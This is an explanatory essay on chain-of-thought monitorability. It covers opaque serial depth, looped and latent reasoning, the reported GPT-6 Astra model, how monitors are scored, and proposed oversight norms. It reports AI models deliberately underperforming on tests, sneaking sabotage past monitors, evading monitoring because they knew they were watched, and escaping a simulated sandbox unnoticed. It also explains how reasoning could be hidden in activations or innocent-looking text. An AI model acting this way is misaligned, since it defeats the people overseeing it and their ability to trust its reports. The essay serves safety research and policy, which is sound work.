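A developer that keeps a model's attempts at its training tasks also keeps the reasoning the model wrote in them. This text is useful to an investigator only if the model does its difficult reasoning in writing. Today's models mostly have to, because of a limitation in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. Newer designs loosen this limitation, and OpenAI has reportedly used one in GPT-6 Astra.

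### Why a Transformer has to write things down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains the limitation with a diagram. The diagram is a grid with a column for each token, in reading order, and a row for each of the model's layers, starting at the bottom. Information enters a column at the bottom and moves up through the layers. It can also move to the right, because a layer can look up what the model computed for earlier tokens. But it can't move down. To get a result from the top back to the bottom, the model has to write it as a token, which it then reads at the bottom of the next column.

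Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer can do one step of a problem, and the problem takes 600 steps that each depend on the one before. The model reaches its last layer after 60 steps and has to write a token before it can continue, so it needs at least nine written tokens between the start and the answer. In practice it would need many more, because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information. If the 600 steps didn't depend on one another, the model could do many of them in parallel and might not need to write anything.

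Korbak and colleagues note that this argument shows only that part of a long chain of reasoning must pass through the text, not that people can understand the text. People usually can, because models learn to write by imitating people. But a model might write down only the harmless parts of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its activations, if that part is short enough. Some dangerous actions may also require little reasoning. The argument is therefore better at ruling out long hidden plans than short ones.

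### Opaque serial depth

How long a hidden plan could be depends on the model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation it can perform between points humans can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) shows how to calculate this depth by breaking a model's arithmetic into simple operations on at most two numbers, such as one addition or multiplication. Operations that don't depend on one another can happen at the same time, so only the longest chain of dependent operations counts. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because the model can add two pairs at once and then add the results.

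Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- **First hidden layer:** each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step), then replaces the result with zero if it is negative (1 step). That makes 2.
- **Second hidden layer:** each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the four products (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step). That makes 4.
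- **Output:** the network multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps). That makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

The same method gives a depth of at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T steps for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text therefore raises the bound by only 20 steps. At the model's maximum context length of 131,072 tokens, the bound is 11,662 steps.

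These figures are upper bounds. The true depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, and finding that circuit is probably impractical. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have to limit the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table of answers to every possible input would make any model look shallow. Their free software calculates a bound in seconds, but for Gemma 3 27B it gives 14,856, about 27% more than the calculation by hand. For safety, overestimating how much a model could do out of sight is better than underestimating it.

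### Do hard tasks need depth?

A limit on depth is reassuring only if difficult tasks need more depth than the model has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely here on a conjecture from complexity theory, NC ≠ P. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NC is the set of problems in P that a huge number of processors could solve very quickly in parallel, using a circuit of reasonable size whose depth grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size. If the conjecture is true, some problems in P take many steps in sequence even with a huge number of processors.

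One likely example is planning in a Markov decision process, which means choosing a series of actions when chance partly determines the results. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that if this problem could be solved by a shallow circuit, so could every other problem in P.

The conjecture is unproved but still seems to stand. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues wrote in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (November 2026) that complexity theorists doubt there are good general ways to reduce a circuit's depth by making it moderately wider. The conjecture is separate from P versus NP and from hypotheses about how much time the hardest logic puzzles take, so a result about those would not by itself settle it.

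A bigger weakness is that the conjecture concerns what happens as problems grow without limit. It doesn't establish whether 11,662 steps are enough to plan a particular break-in, or whether the tasks people worry about resemble the ones that need depth.

Small increases in depth can also matter. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies the problems of recognising a type of pattern that requires tracking a changing state and of working out whether two points in a network are connected. Under standard conjectures, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve either problem for inputs of every length, but one whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can solve both. The logarithm of a million is only twice that of a thousand, so doubling a model's depth might let it handle much longer versions of such problems without writing out intermediate steps.

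### How depth grows in other designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare how opaque serial depth grows in several designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens, D is the model's width (how many numbers it passes between layers for each token), and C is the number of latent reasoning steps. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | Growth in opaque serial depth | Effect of doubling the length |
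|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | L × (log T + log D) | Adds a little |
| Transformer with recurrent blocks | (L + T) × log D | Nearly doubles it in long texts |
| Continuous latent reasoning | L × C × (log T + log D) | Slightly more than doubles it |
| Unreadable memory kept between sessions | No bound | No bound |

A recurrent block keeps a running summary and updates it at every token, so a chain of computation can get longer with each token, even within the same layer. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Meta's 2024 research system COCONUT does this. An agent that saves activations and reads them again in later sessions could keep extending the same chain for years.

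Sheffield and colleagues, most of whom work at Redwood Research, estimate the depth of a standard Transformer with L layers, width D and a text of T tokens as L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17). With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, the depth is about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. If the same model reasoned in activations for 10,000 steps before writing anything, its depth would be about 49 million. By contrast, the deepest open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth of no more than 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that.

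The formula for recurrent blocks gives a worst case. Kimi K3 contains recurrent blocks called Gated DeltaNets, which make it deeper per layer than most models, but it still comes under the 17,000 limit, probably because such blocks can process many tokens in parallel. An overseer who knows only that a model is recurrent therefore knows fairly little about how much hidden reasoning it could do.

A large depth removes the guarantee that long reasoning will appear in the text, but a model may not use that depth.

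### Looped Transformers and Astra

A looped Transformer passes the same internal representation through some of its layers several times before producing a token, which is called recurrent depth. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2, a small open-weight model that runs its 22 layers twice. This makes it as deep as a 44-layer model while storing the weights of only 22 layers, but it needs almost twice as much computation as with one pass. Its developers found that more passes barely improved the model and made training much slower.

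Developers have good reasons to want models to reason without words. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) points out that extra loops let a model compute more without using more memory or lengthening the text. Activations can also carry more information than words. A list of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much as a token, though a model may not use most of that capacity.

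On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that the report relied on an anonymous source. ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read.) Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra used recurrence, and *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI would share more details of the architecture later. In November, Sheffield and colleagues could still cite only reporting that Astra may use recurrent depth.

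If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from being a model that reasons in activations for thousands of steps. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, and more recent models are a more useful comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. The depth of open-weight models has grown so slowly that a doubling would normally take years.

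Raschka calls looping a tiny architectural tweak and considers the alarm about it overblown. Looping adds computation between tokens, as making a model bigger does, and it doesn't stop the model from writing out its reasoning. This seems right for a given depth, since 60 layers run twice are no deeper than 120 layers run once.

A developer can add depth more easily to a looped model than to a standard one. Making a standard model ten times as deep means training and storing a far larger model, while a looped model might only need more loops. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues ran a small looped model for 64 loops after training it with an average of 32. The Nanbeige result suggests that extra loops may stop helping much sooner, but it also comes from a small model, and there is no public evidence about one of Astra's size.

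Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

### How shared storage could remove the bound

Capping the number of loops limits opaque serial depth only if information must still become text before it can move back down the grid. That depends on how the model stores its internal states.

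When a Transformer processes a token, it saves some activations from each layer to reuse when processing later tokens. A looped model that saved a separate set for each loop would need a lot of memory, so its designers can make several loops share the same storage.

Suppose a model goes through ten loops for each token but has only five storage slots. The sixth loop overwrites what the first loop saved, the seventh overwrites the second, and so on. When the model starts its first loop on the next token, it reads the result of the previous token's sixth loop from the first slot, so a late result reaches an early stage without being written out in words.

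Each new token can extend the chain by about five loops. After 1,000 tokens, the chain could be about 5,000 loops long, even though no token went through more than ten. The model would have to keep producing tokens to extend the chain, but they could be meaningless filler. Geiping and colleagues described such a scheme and noted that it makes the computation deeper than the number of loops per token.

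This makes Pachocki's statement harder to interpret, because it doesn't specify whether the depth is for one token or a whole answer. It rules out long chains of this kind only if the depth is for a whole answer. OpenAI hasn't described how Astra stores its states, and nothing published shows that Astra shares them between loops. OpenAI could settle much of the question by explaining how it measured depth.

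### DiffusionGemma and restoring readability

The best evidence that people can make latent reasoning readable again comes from DiffusionGemma, a Google model. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block for up to 48 rounds, rather than writing from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studied what the model passes from each round to the next.

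The model passes on a readable draft and, for each position in the block, a list of numbers. The list is an average of the internal representations of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model gives each token at that position. If the model gives "cat" and "dog" similar probabilities, the list can contain a mixture of both, while the draft shows only one word.

If people can't read these mixtures, all 48 rounds form one long hidden chain. The software then calculates an opaque serial depth of at most 608,016, which is 28.6 times the 21,235 for the corresponding standard model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. This is a worst case, because DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which would make it roughly seven to ten times as deep as the standard model.

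Engels and colleagues then changed the mixtures so that they effectively carried information about only the eight most likely tokens at each position. The model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. It also did as well with only tokens that had a probability of at least 3%. If people can read what passes between rounds, the depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of the standard model.

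The researchers also used 800 real user prompts to check whether the listed tokens were meaningful. Most of those above the 3% threshold were guesses at the final text. They matched the word that ended up in that position or nearby, or had a similar meaning. The lists of eight contained more apparent nonsense, because by the later rounds the model was often almost certain of one token and the other seven were close to arbitrary.

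This is encouraging because the researchers didn't have to retrain the model or give up any performance. However, with eight tokens per position and 14 rounds, the record is 112 times as long as the answer. An AI monitor could read it, but a person could check only a small part.

Readable snapshots also don't fully explain how the model got from one to the next. In one case, DiffusionGemma had to state how many perfect squares lie between 400 and 800 and then list them. It guessed wrong, wrote the list, and then corrected the number. Someone reading only the finished answer would assume it had counted first. Even so, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of monitorability, which measure how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing.

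Engels and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to future models. DiffusionGemma's design pushes its mixtures towards the representations of real words, which other designs might not do. Heavy training that rewards only correct answers could also teach a model to use the mixtures in ways that no list of words would describe.

Sheffield and colleagues use a stricter definition of readable. A point in the computation counts only if the model learned to produce human-understandable output there, such as text or code. The developer also must not have since widened the range of outputs or trained the model to treat its words as another kind of data. Blends of several tokens don't count. Taken literally, this definition means DiffusionGemma's depth would stay high even after the eight-token change.

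A developer can apply the strict rule before training a model, whereas the experiments on DiffusionGemma needed a finished one. But the rule wrongly counts written reasoning as readable even if ordinary training has turned it into gibberish, and it wrongly excludes mixtures that researchers have shown they can mostly read. It is a sensible test for deciding what to build, but experiments are better for judging an existing model.

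### How hard a switch would be to reverse

If developers adopted latent reasoning and later went back to reasoning in words, they would lose whatever performance it had given them. On current evidence, this might not be much. Using more than two loops barely improved Nanbeige's performance, and DiffusionGemma didn't need most of the information its mixtures could carry. The loss could be much larger for a model trained to make full use of its activations. Going back would therefore get harder as latent reasoning became more useful, because developers would have more performance to give up.

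Retraining is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because developers often replace their leading models. A company could return to written reasoning with its next model and use an older one in the meantime. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* is about adding loops to already trained models, so changing this part of a design doesn't always mean starting again. Removing loops may be harder than adding them, because the model may have come to depend on them.

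A company could also use its latent-reasoning model to train a replacement that writes its reasoning out. Sheffield and colleagues warn that the replacement might inherit some of the original model's dangers. For example, it could learn to hide information in innocent-looking text, a skill it might not have developed on its own. They suggest that companies disclose when they train models this way.

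The switch would be much harder to undo if agents communicated in activations. Suppose 100 agents work in sequence, each with an opaque serial depth of 5,000. If they pass written notes, the group's depth is still 5,000 because it starts again at every note, but it could reach 500,000 if they pass activations. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack drew on the agents' messages to each other. If those agents had exchanged activations, the investigators would have had to decode each message before reading it.

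A company whose agents communicate in activations could switch them back to text on its own. If thousands of companies' agents exchanged activations with each other, each company would need the others to switch too, much as networks did with IPv6. Exchange between companies seems less likely, because one model generally can't use another's activations. Companies would have to agree on a translation and update it whenever one of them changed models, whereas text works with every model. Communication in activations will probably appear first among copies of the same model, where it is also easiest to stop.

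Stored memories would be a harder problem. If an agent had spent three years saving what it learned about a business as activations, a replacement that used text couldn't read any of it. The business would have to translate the memories into text, probably losing some information, or start again. It could avoid this by having the agent also save every memory as text from the beginning, but only if the text contained the information the agent actually used.

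Competition could keep developers from going back to written reasoning even if all of them would prefer to. A company that gave up latent reasoning on its own would have a slower or more expensive model than its rivals. As with access for auditors, though, an agreement or a law would have to cover only a few leading developers. Those developers also benefit from readable reasoning, because it helps them catch a model cheating in training. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. But he also reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on written reasoning, for reasons other than architecture.

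Developers that use latent reasoning would therefore not yet find it hard to return to written reasoning. The models known to use latent reasoning are small or use little of it, and any of their developers could stop without anyone else's agreement. Returning would be much harder if latent reasoning gave models a large performance advantage, several competing developers relied on it, and models had accumulated years of unreadable memories. Whether this would lock out later alignment measures depends on whether overseers had a good substitute for written reasoning, such as tools that translate activations into text.

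## Whether written reasoning stays useful for oversight

GPT-6 Astra still writes out its reasoning, but that text gives OpenAI's monitors less information than earlier models' reasoning did. Written reasoning can therefore lose much of its value for oversight even if developers never widely adopt latent reasoning. If the cause is a convention, such as how developers reward a model during training, developers could change it. If more capable models need to write less, overseers could recover the lost information only by using weaker models or by finding something other than written reasoning to monitor.

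In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. Its paper *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

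### How researchers measure monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports OpenAI's tests. The monitor, another language model, reads some or all of what an agent produced and judges whether the agent did a particular thing. To score the monitor, the researchers need to know the right answer, which they arrange in three ways.

In an intervention test, researchers change one detail and see whether the agent behaves differently. For example, an agent might answer cybersecurity questions, with some prompts warning that it won't be deployed if it turns out to have advanced knowledge. If it does worse with the warning, the warning is the reason, and a monitor reading the agent's reasoning should find signs of that, such as one agent's statement, "So choose C to be wrong."

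In a process test, the problem has only a few known solutions. If an agent correctly solves a problem that requires a certain theorem, the monitor should be able to find the theorem in the reasoning. In an outcome test, the result itself shows what the agent did. If an agent makes every check pass on an impossible coding task, it must have tampered with the checks.

The researchers score a monitor with a number called g-mean²:

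g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it clears. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that catches 80% of sabotage and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Guessing at random scores 0.25. A monitor that never flags anything scores zero, although it would be 99% accurate if only 1% of runs involved sabotage. Accuracy also depends on how often a model misbehaves, which makes it a poor way to compare models.

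A monitor with a high g-mean² can still leave people with many false alarms to review. A monitor that flags 99% of sabotaged runs and passes 99% of the others scores 0.98. If 100 runs in a million involve sabotage, it catches 99 of them and also raises about 10,000 false alarms.

Guan and colleagues stress that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. An agent that reasons candidly in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that can't read French. They found that most models were easy to monitor, though not perfectly. Monitors that saw only the written reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning, in which developers set a model tasks and reward success, did not materially reduce monitorability.

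### Two warning signs

As models become better behaved, researchers have fewer examples of misbehaviour for testing monitors, so they also track two model abilities that would make monitoring harder.

One question is how much a model can do without writing anything down. AISI tests this by giving models mathematics problems and forbidding written working. It measures the problems' difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December results, puts Astra at about 40 minutes. Astra's September figure was about 30 minutes, and no model tested before Astra had exceeded about 6. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the model's safety documents, quotes AISI's warning that Astra might have met some of the problems in training. Outsiders can't easily check the results because OpenAI doesn't offer the public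 a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

The other ability is controllability, or how far a model can shape its written reasoning when asked to. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. Thirteen models followed the instruction about reasoning between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

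Six months later, the numbers looked very different. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the Astra system card reports these rates of compliance:

| Model | Reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Writing in lowercase wouldn't help a model hide sabotage, and a model that can leave out a word on request may not be able to leave out a plan. AISI found that recent models still struggle to keep unwanted content out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. Its tests also gave explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models leave content out unprompted. However, Astra tends to need fewer words for a given task, and short text is easier to control, so a comparison at equal lengths may understate how much has changed.

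### What overseers lost with Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as saying that the decline also affects monitors that see everything, including actions. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. In a few cases, Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew it was being monitored, which Sol had not done.

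OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company has found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disagrees, and gives the example of a revolutionary who knows the secret police will read his notebook but can still write down train times, because they aren't incriminating. A model could likewise write out the innocent parts of a harmful task, and so could complete harder tasks than it could with no writing at all. This seems right, so the 40-minute figure is not an upper limit on what Astra could do unnoticed.

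Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and was flagged 90 times, while Astra was flagged 45 times. Astra may have misbehaved 50 times with the same detection rate, or 100 times with half the detection rate. The first explanation is more likely, because ordinary monitoring does not seem to have become that much worse. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, said in September that monitors reading both actions and reasoning still worked reliably. But some of the apparent improvement in behaviour could be due to worse detection, and the number of flags isn't enough to tell how much.

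### Why monitorability is falling

In September Korbak attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to the model's architecture or any direct pressure on its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, examined four possible causes and found that each could affect one of the two warning signs. The last column of this table is an inference from those findings.

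| Cause | Effect | What a developer would give up by avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | More reasoning without text | A more capable model |
| Some changes of architecture | More reasoning without text | Whatever the new design added |
| Reinforcement learning | More control over the text | Perhaps little, if different tasks or rewards would do |
| Training on text written by models | More control over the text | Cheap data, or the effort of filtering it |

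In March, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their reasoning. In one small open model, the score for control fell by more than a factor of ten. Korbak's finding on Astra partly reverses this result. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models.

Pachocki, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, offers a possible explanation. Models now train in more complicated settings, where their reasoning mixes with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. A model that learns to word its messages carefully could carry the habit into its private reasoning, even though nobody meant to train it. If this is the main cause, developers could address it, for example by separating the two kinds of text more strictly.

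Pretraining is harder to change, because what seems to do the damage is the very thing developers are trying to improve. They measure it with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well. If a model gives the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, this comes to 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

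Better prediction plausibly helps a model reason silently, because much text gives an answer without the working. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =", for example, a model has to arrive at 408 before it writes anything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning. The evidence is a correlation, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, but it agrees with what OpenAI found.

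This correlation is bad news for overseers because perplexity is still falling. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) discusses OpenAI's published perplexity measurements for its models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased successor, on code the models had not seen in training. If the correlation holds, silent reasoning will keep improving even if no developer changes its models' architecture or makes a mistake in training.

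Even as models become more capable, a company can often get a fuller record of reasoning by running a smaller model that thinks for longer instead of a large one that thinks briefly. The results are similar, but the computing costs more, which Guan and colleagues call a monitorability tax. A bank might pay 30% more for an agent that moves money but nothing extra for one that drafts newsletters. This isn't possible for the hardest tasks, where the large model already has to think for as long as it can and no smaller model can match it.

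### How much architecture adds

OpenAI and its critics agree that architecture can increase silent reasoning. They disagree about whether it did so noticeably in Astra, which reportedly passes its activations through some layers more than once. OpenAI says any effect was small. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that it is too large to fit the earlier trend. The paper calls the unexplained part "dark matter".

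The disagreement is partly about which models to include when fitting a line relating perplexity to silent reasoning. If Astra is included, it pulls the line towards itself and looks fairly normal. draganover fitted the line to earlier models only. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the analysis, Astra then lies about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra lies about 8 above it on another. A standard deviation here is the typical distance of the earlier models from the line.

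Leaving Astra out is the better way to test whether Astra is unusual, but the precise figures don't mean much because the handful of earlier models give only a rough idea of normal variation. Looping could explain the gap, but so could new training data, changes to reinforcement learning, or test problems that leaked into the training set. OpenAI could test whether looping is responsible by training two small models with the same perplexity, one looped and one not, and comparing how much each can do without writing out its reasoning.

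The cause of the decline matters for lock-out. Any part that comes from architecture or training methods results from a convention, or from a choice that could become one if other developers copied Astra, and developers could agree to avoid it. Any part that comes from better prediction does not meet the removal condition, because no deployment convention took anything away. Overseers would be just as badly off in that case, but changing conventions would do little to help them.

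### The rule against grading written reasoning

Leading developers mostly try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning. If a developer penalises bad thoughts, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by no longer writing the thoughts down, and the second is often easier to learn.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* recounts that OpenAI found in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning may keep misbehaving in ways the monitor can't detect. Anyone who judged such a model by the monitor's results would wrongly conclude that the training had stopped the misbehavior.

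OpenAI has also accidentally graded reasoning in several models. It investigated whether this had made them harder to monitor and concluded that substantial effects were unlikely. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic has made the same mistake, and *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that this may be why Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did.

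*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier research on the effects of such training as inconsistent. One likely reason is that only some penalties conflict with the task. For example, if shortcuts help a model score well, a penalty for discussing them gives it an incentive to keep taking them without mentioning them. A penalty for untidy reasoning would create much less incentive to hide what the model is doing.

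Even a developer that follows the rule perfectly may train its model to hide things. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen when developers grade only the final answer:

1. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may pick up a general habit of looking safe, and apply it to its reasoning as well.
2. Each token depends on the ones before it, so innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking answers. When developers reward the answer, they also reinforce the reasoning that came before it.

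The paper introduces a countermeasure for each, so the problem may be manageable. Even so, the claim "we never grade the reasoning" provides less assurance than it seems to.

The rule might also prohibit a remedy that Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows. They measure this with mutual information, which here means how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer. If a model agrees to half of a set of harmful requests, a reader who sees no reasoning has one bit of uncertainty about whether it will agree to each request. The mutual information is one bit if the reasoning always reveals the model's choice and zero if it never helps predict it.

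Bakker and Anwar tested this method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, including one trained against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one. Its weakness in principle is that reasoning can be informative without being readable by people, since a private code could carry just as much information. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model as capable as Astra.

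A ban on all rewards for written reasoning would forbid rewards for how much the reasoning reveals, along with the harmful rewards for how acceptable it looks. It would be better to ban only the harmful kind and let developers experiment with the other, provided they publish the results.

### What else an overseer could read

The most obvious alternative is to monitor actions. An agent that deletes a database has to issue a command, however little it writes beforehand. OpenAI's action monitors reportedly work slightly better on Astra than on earlier models. AISI got less reassuring results when it tested whether models could escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models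 and 32% for an unnamed newer model.

That 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it refused equally often in the weakest environment, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

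Even a perfect action monitor would miss a model that deliberately does badly on a test, or one that behaves well only because it has recognised the test, since neither takes a forbidden action. To catch these models, an overseer needs evidence of why they acted as they did.

Guan and colleagues asked a model follow-up questions after it had acted and let the monitor read the model's reasoning about those questions. This improved monitorability substantially in many of their tests. The method takes little extra compute and needs no access to activations, but it would probably work worst on a model that was trying to conceal something.

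Activations can provide evidence that is missing from a model's written reasoning. A probe takes little compute to run on every token, but someone has to decide in advance what it should detect and collect examples. Tools that translate activations into text can reveal things nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used them to find that Claude had recognized tests without saying so. The translations can be wrong, so they are better for identifying possible problems than for confirming them. In the debate over silent reasoning, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has pointed to monitors that inspect activations directly, according to Barlark.

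The Astra system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives that OpenAI is investigating, but when the model came out, Korbak said there was no good substitute for monitoring written reasoning. So the condition that nothing else gives the same result probably holds for now. That would change if tools for reading activations became reliable enough to replace the text.

Reading activations also has two drawbacks that better tools won't remove. It requires white-box access, so customers and most auditors would depend on the developer even more than they do now. And if a developer used an activation monitor as a training signal, the model could learn to satisfy the monitor, just as it can with written reasoning, so the rule against grading would have to cover activations too.

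Several imperfect monitors may be good enough together. If two monitors each miss 40% of bad behaviour, for unrelated reasons, only 16% gets past both. If they tend to miss the same cases, as much as 40% could. Monitors of actions, text and activations should fail for somewhat different reasons, but developers have published little about how often they miss the same behaviour.

### Norms that would bind a competitor

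Most proposals begin with disclosure. Korbak and colleagues asked developers in 2025 to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers create standard tests and publish the results with each model. OpenAI has made this easier by releasing many of its tests for other companies to run, and it has added results to the system cards of several older models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, asks developers to report four indicators: whether the reasoning reads naturally, whether it is faithful, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning helps them do so. It also asks developers to give third parties access to the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them publishes the full set of indicators.

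Disclosure would at least let people notice a decline, but it wouldn't prevent one, because a company could publish a terrible score and release the model anyway.

OpenAI has gone a little further by promising not to accept a loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. It hasn't said what the limit is, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra came to it. A useful limit needs a number, which could be one of two kinds.

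The first would restrict how developers build models, for example by capping their opaque serial depth. An inspector could check compliance from the design, before training. But if OpenAI is right that Astra's decline came mostly from capability, the cap would have prevented little of it.

The second rule would set a minimum test result, such as requiring monitors to catch 95% of sabotage attempts in a standard set of tests. This would cover every cause of decline, including ones that nobody has identified yet. However, it is easier to cheat, since a developer could train on the tests and a model might recognise them. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem by keeping their tests secret and changing them often. The two rules have different weaknesses, which is a good argument for having both.

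Neither would last long if only one company promised it, because of the same competition that could keep developers from giving up latent reasoning. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks all developers should want shared limits, because nobody benefits from very capable models that can do severe harm undetected. Monitoring helps a developer's own business, since customers don't want agents that cheat. But the developer doesn't bear all the harm of a failure, so left to itself it will probably preserve less monitorability than the public would want.

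*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) explains that under the European Union's code of practice, companies report monitorability in a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. This reporting duty doesn't require companies to reach any particular level of monitorability, and the code applies only to those that sign it. Pachocki wants to go further and turn companies' voluntary safety policies into widely mandated conditions for continuing development, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Such a mandate would bind competitors wherever the law applied, but it would do less about a developer in another country that released its weights, unless that country adopted the same rule.

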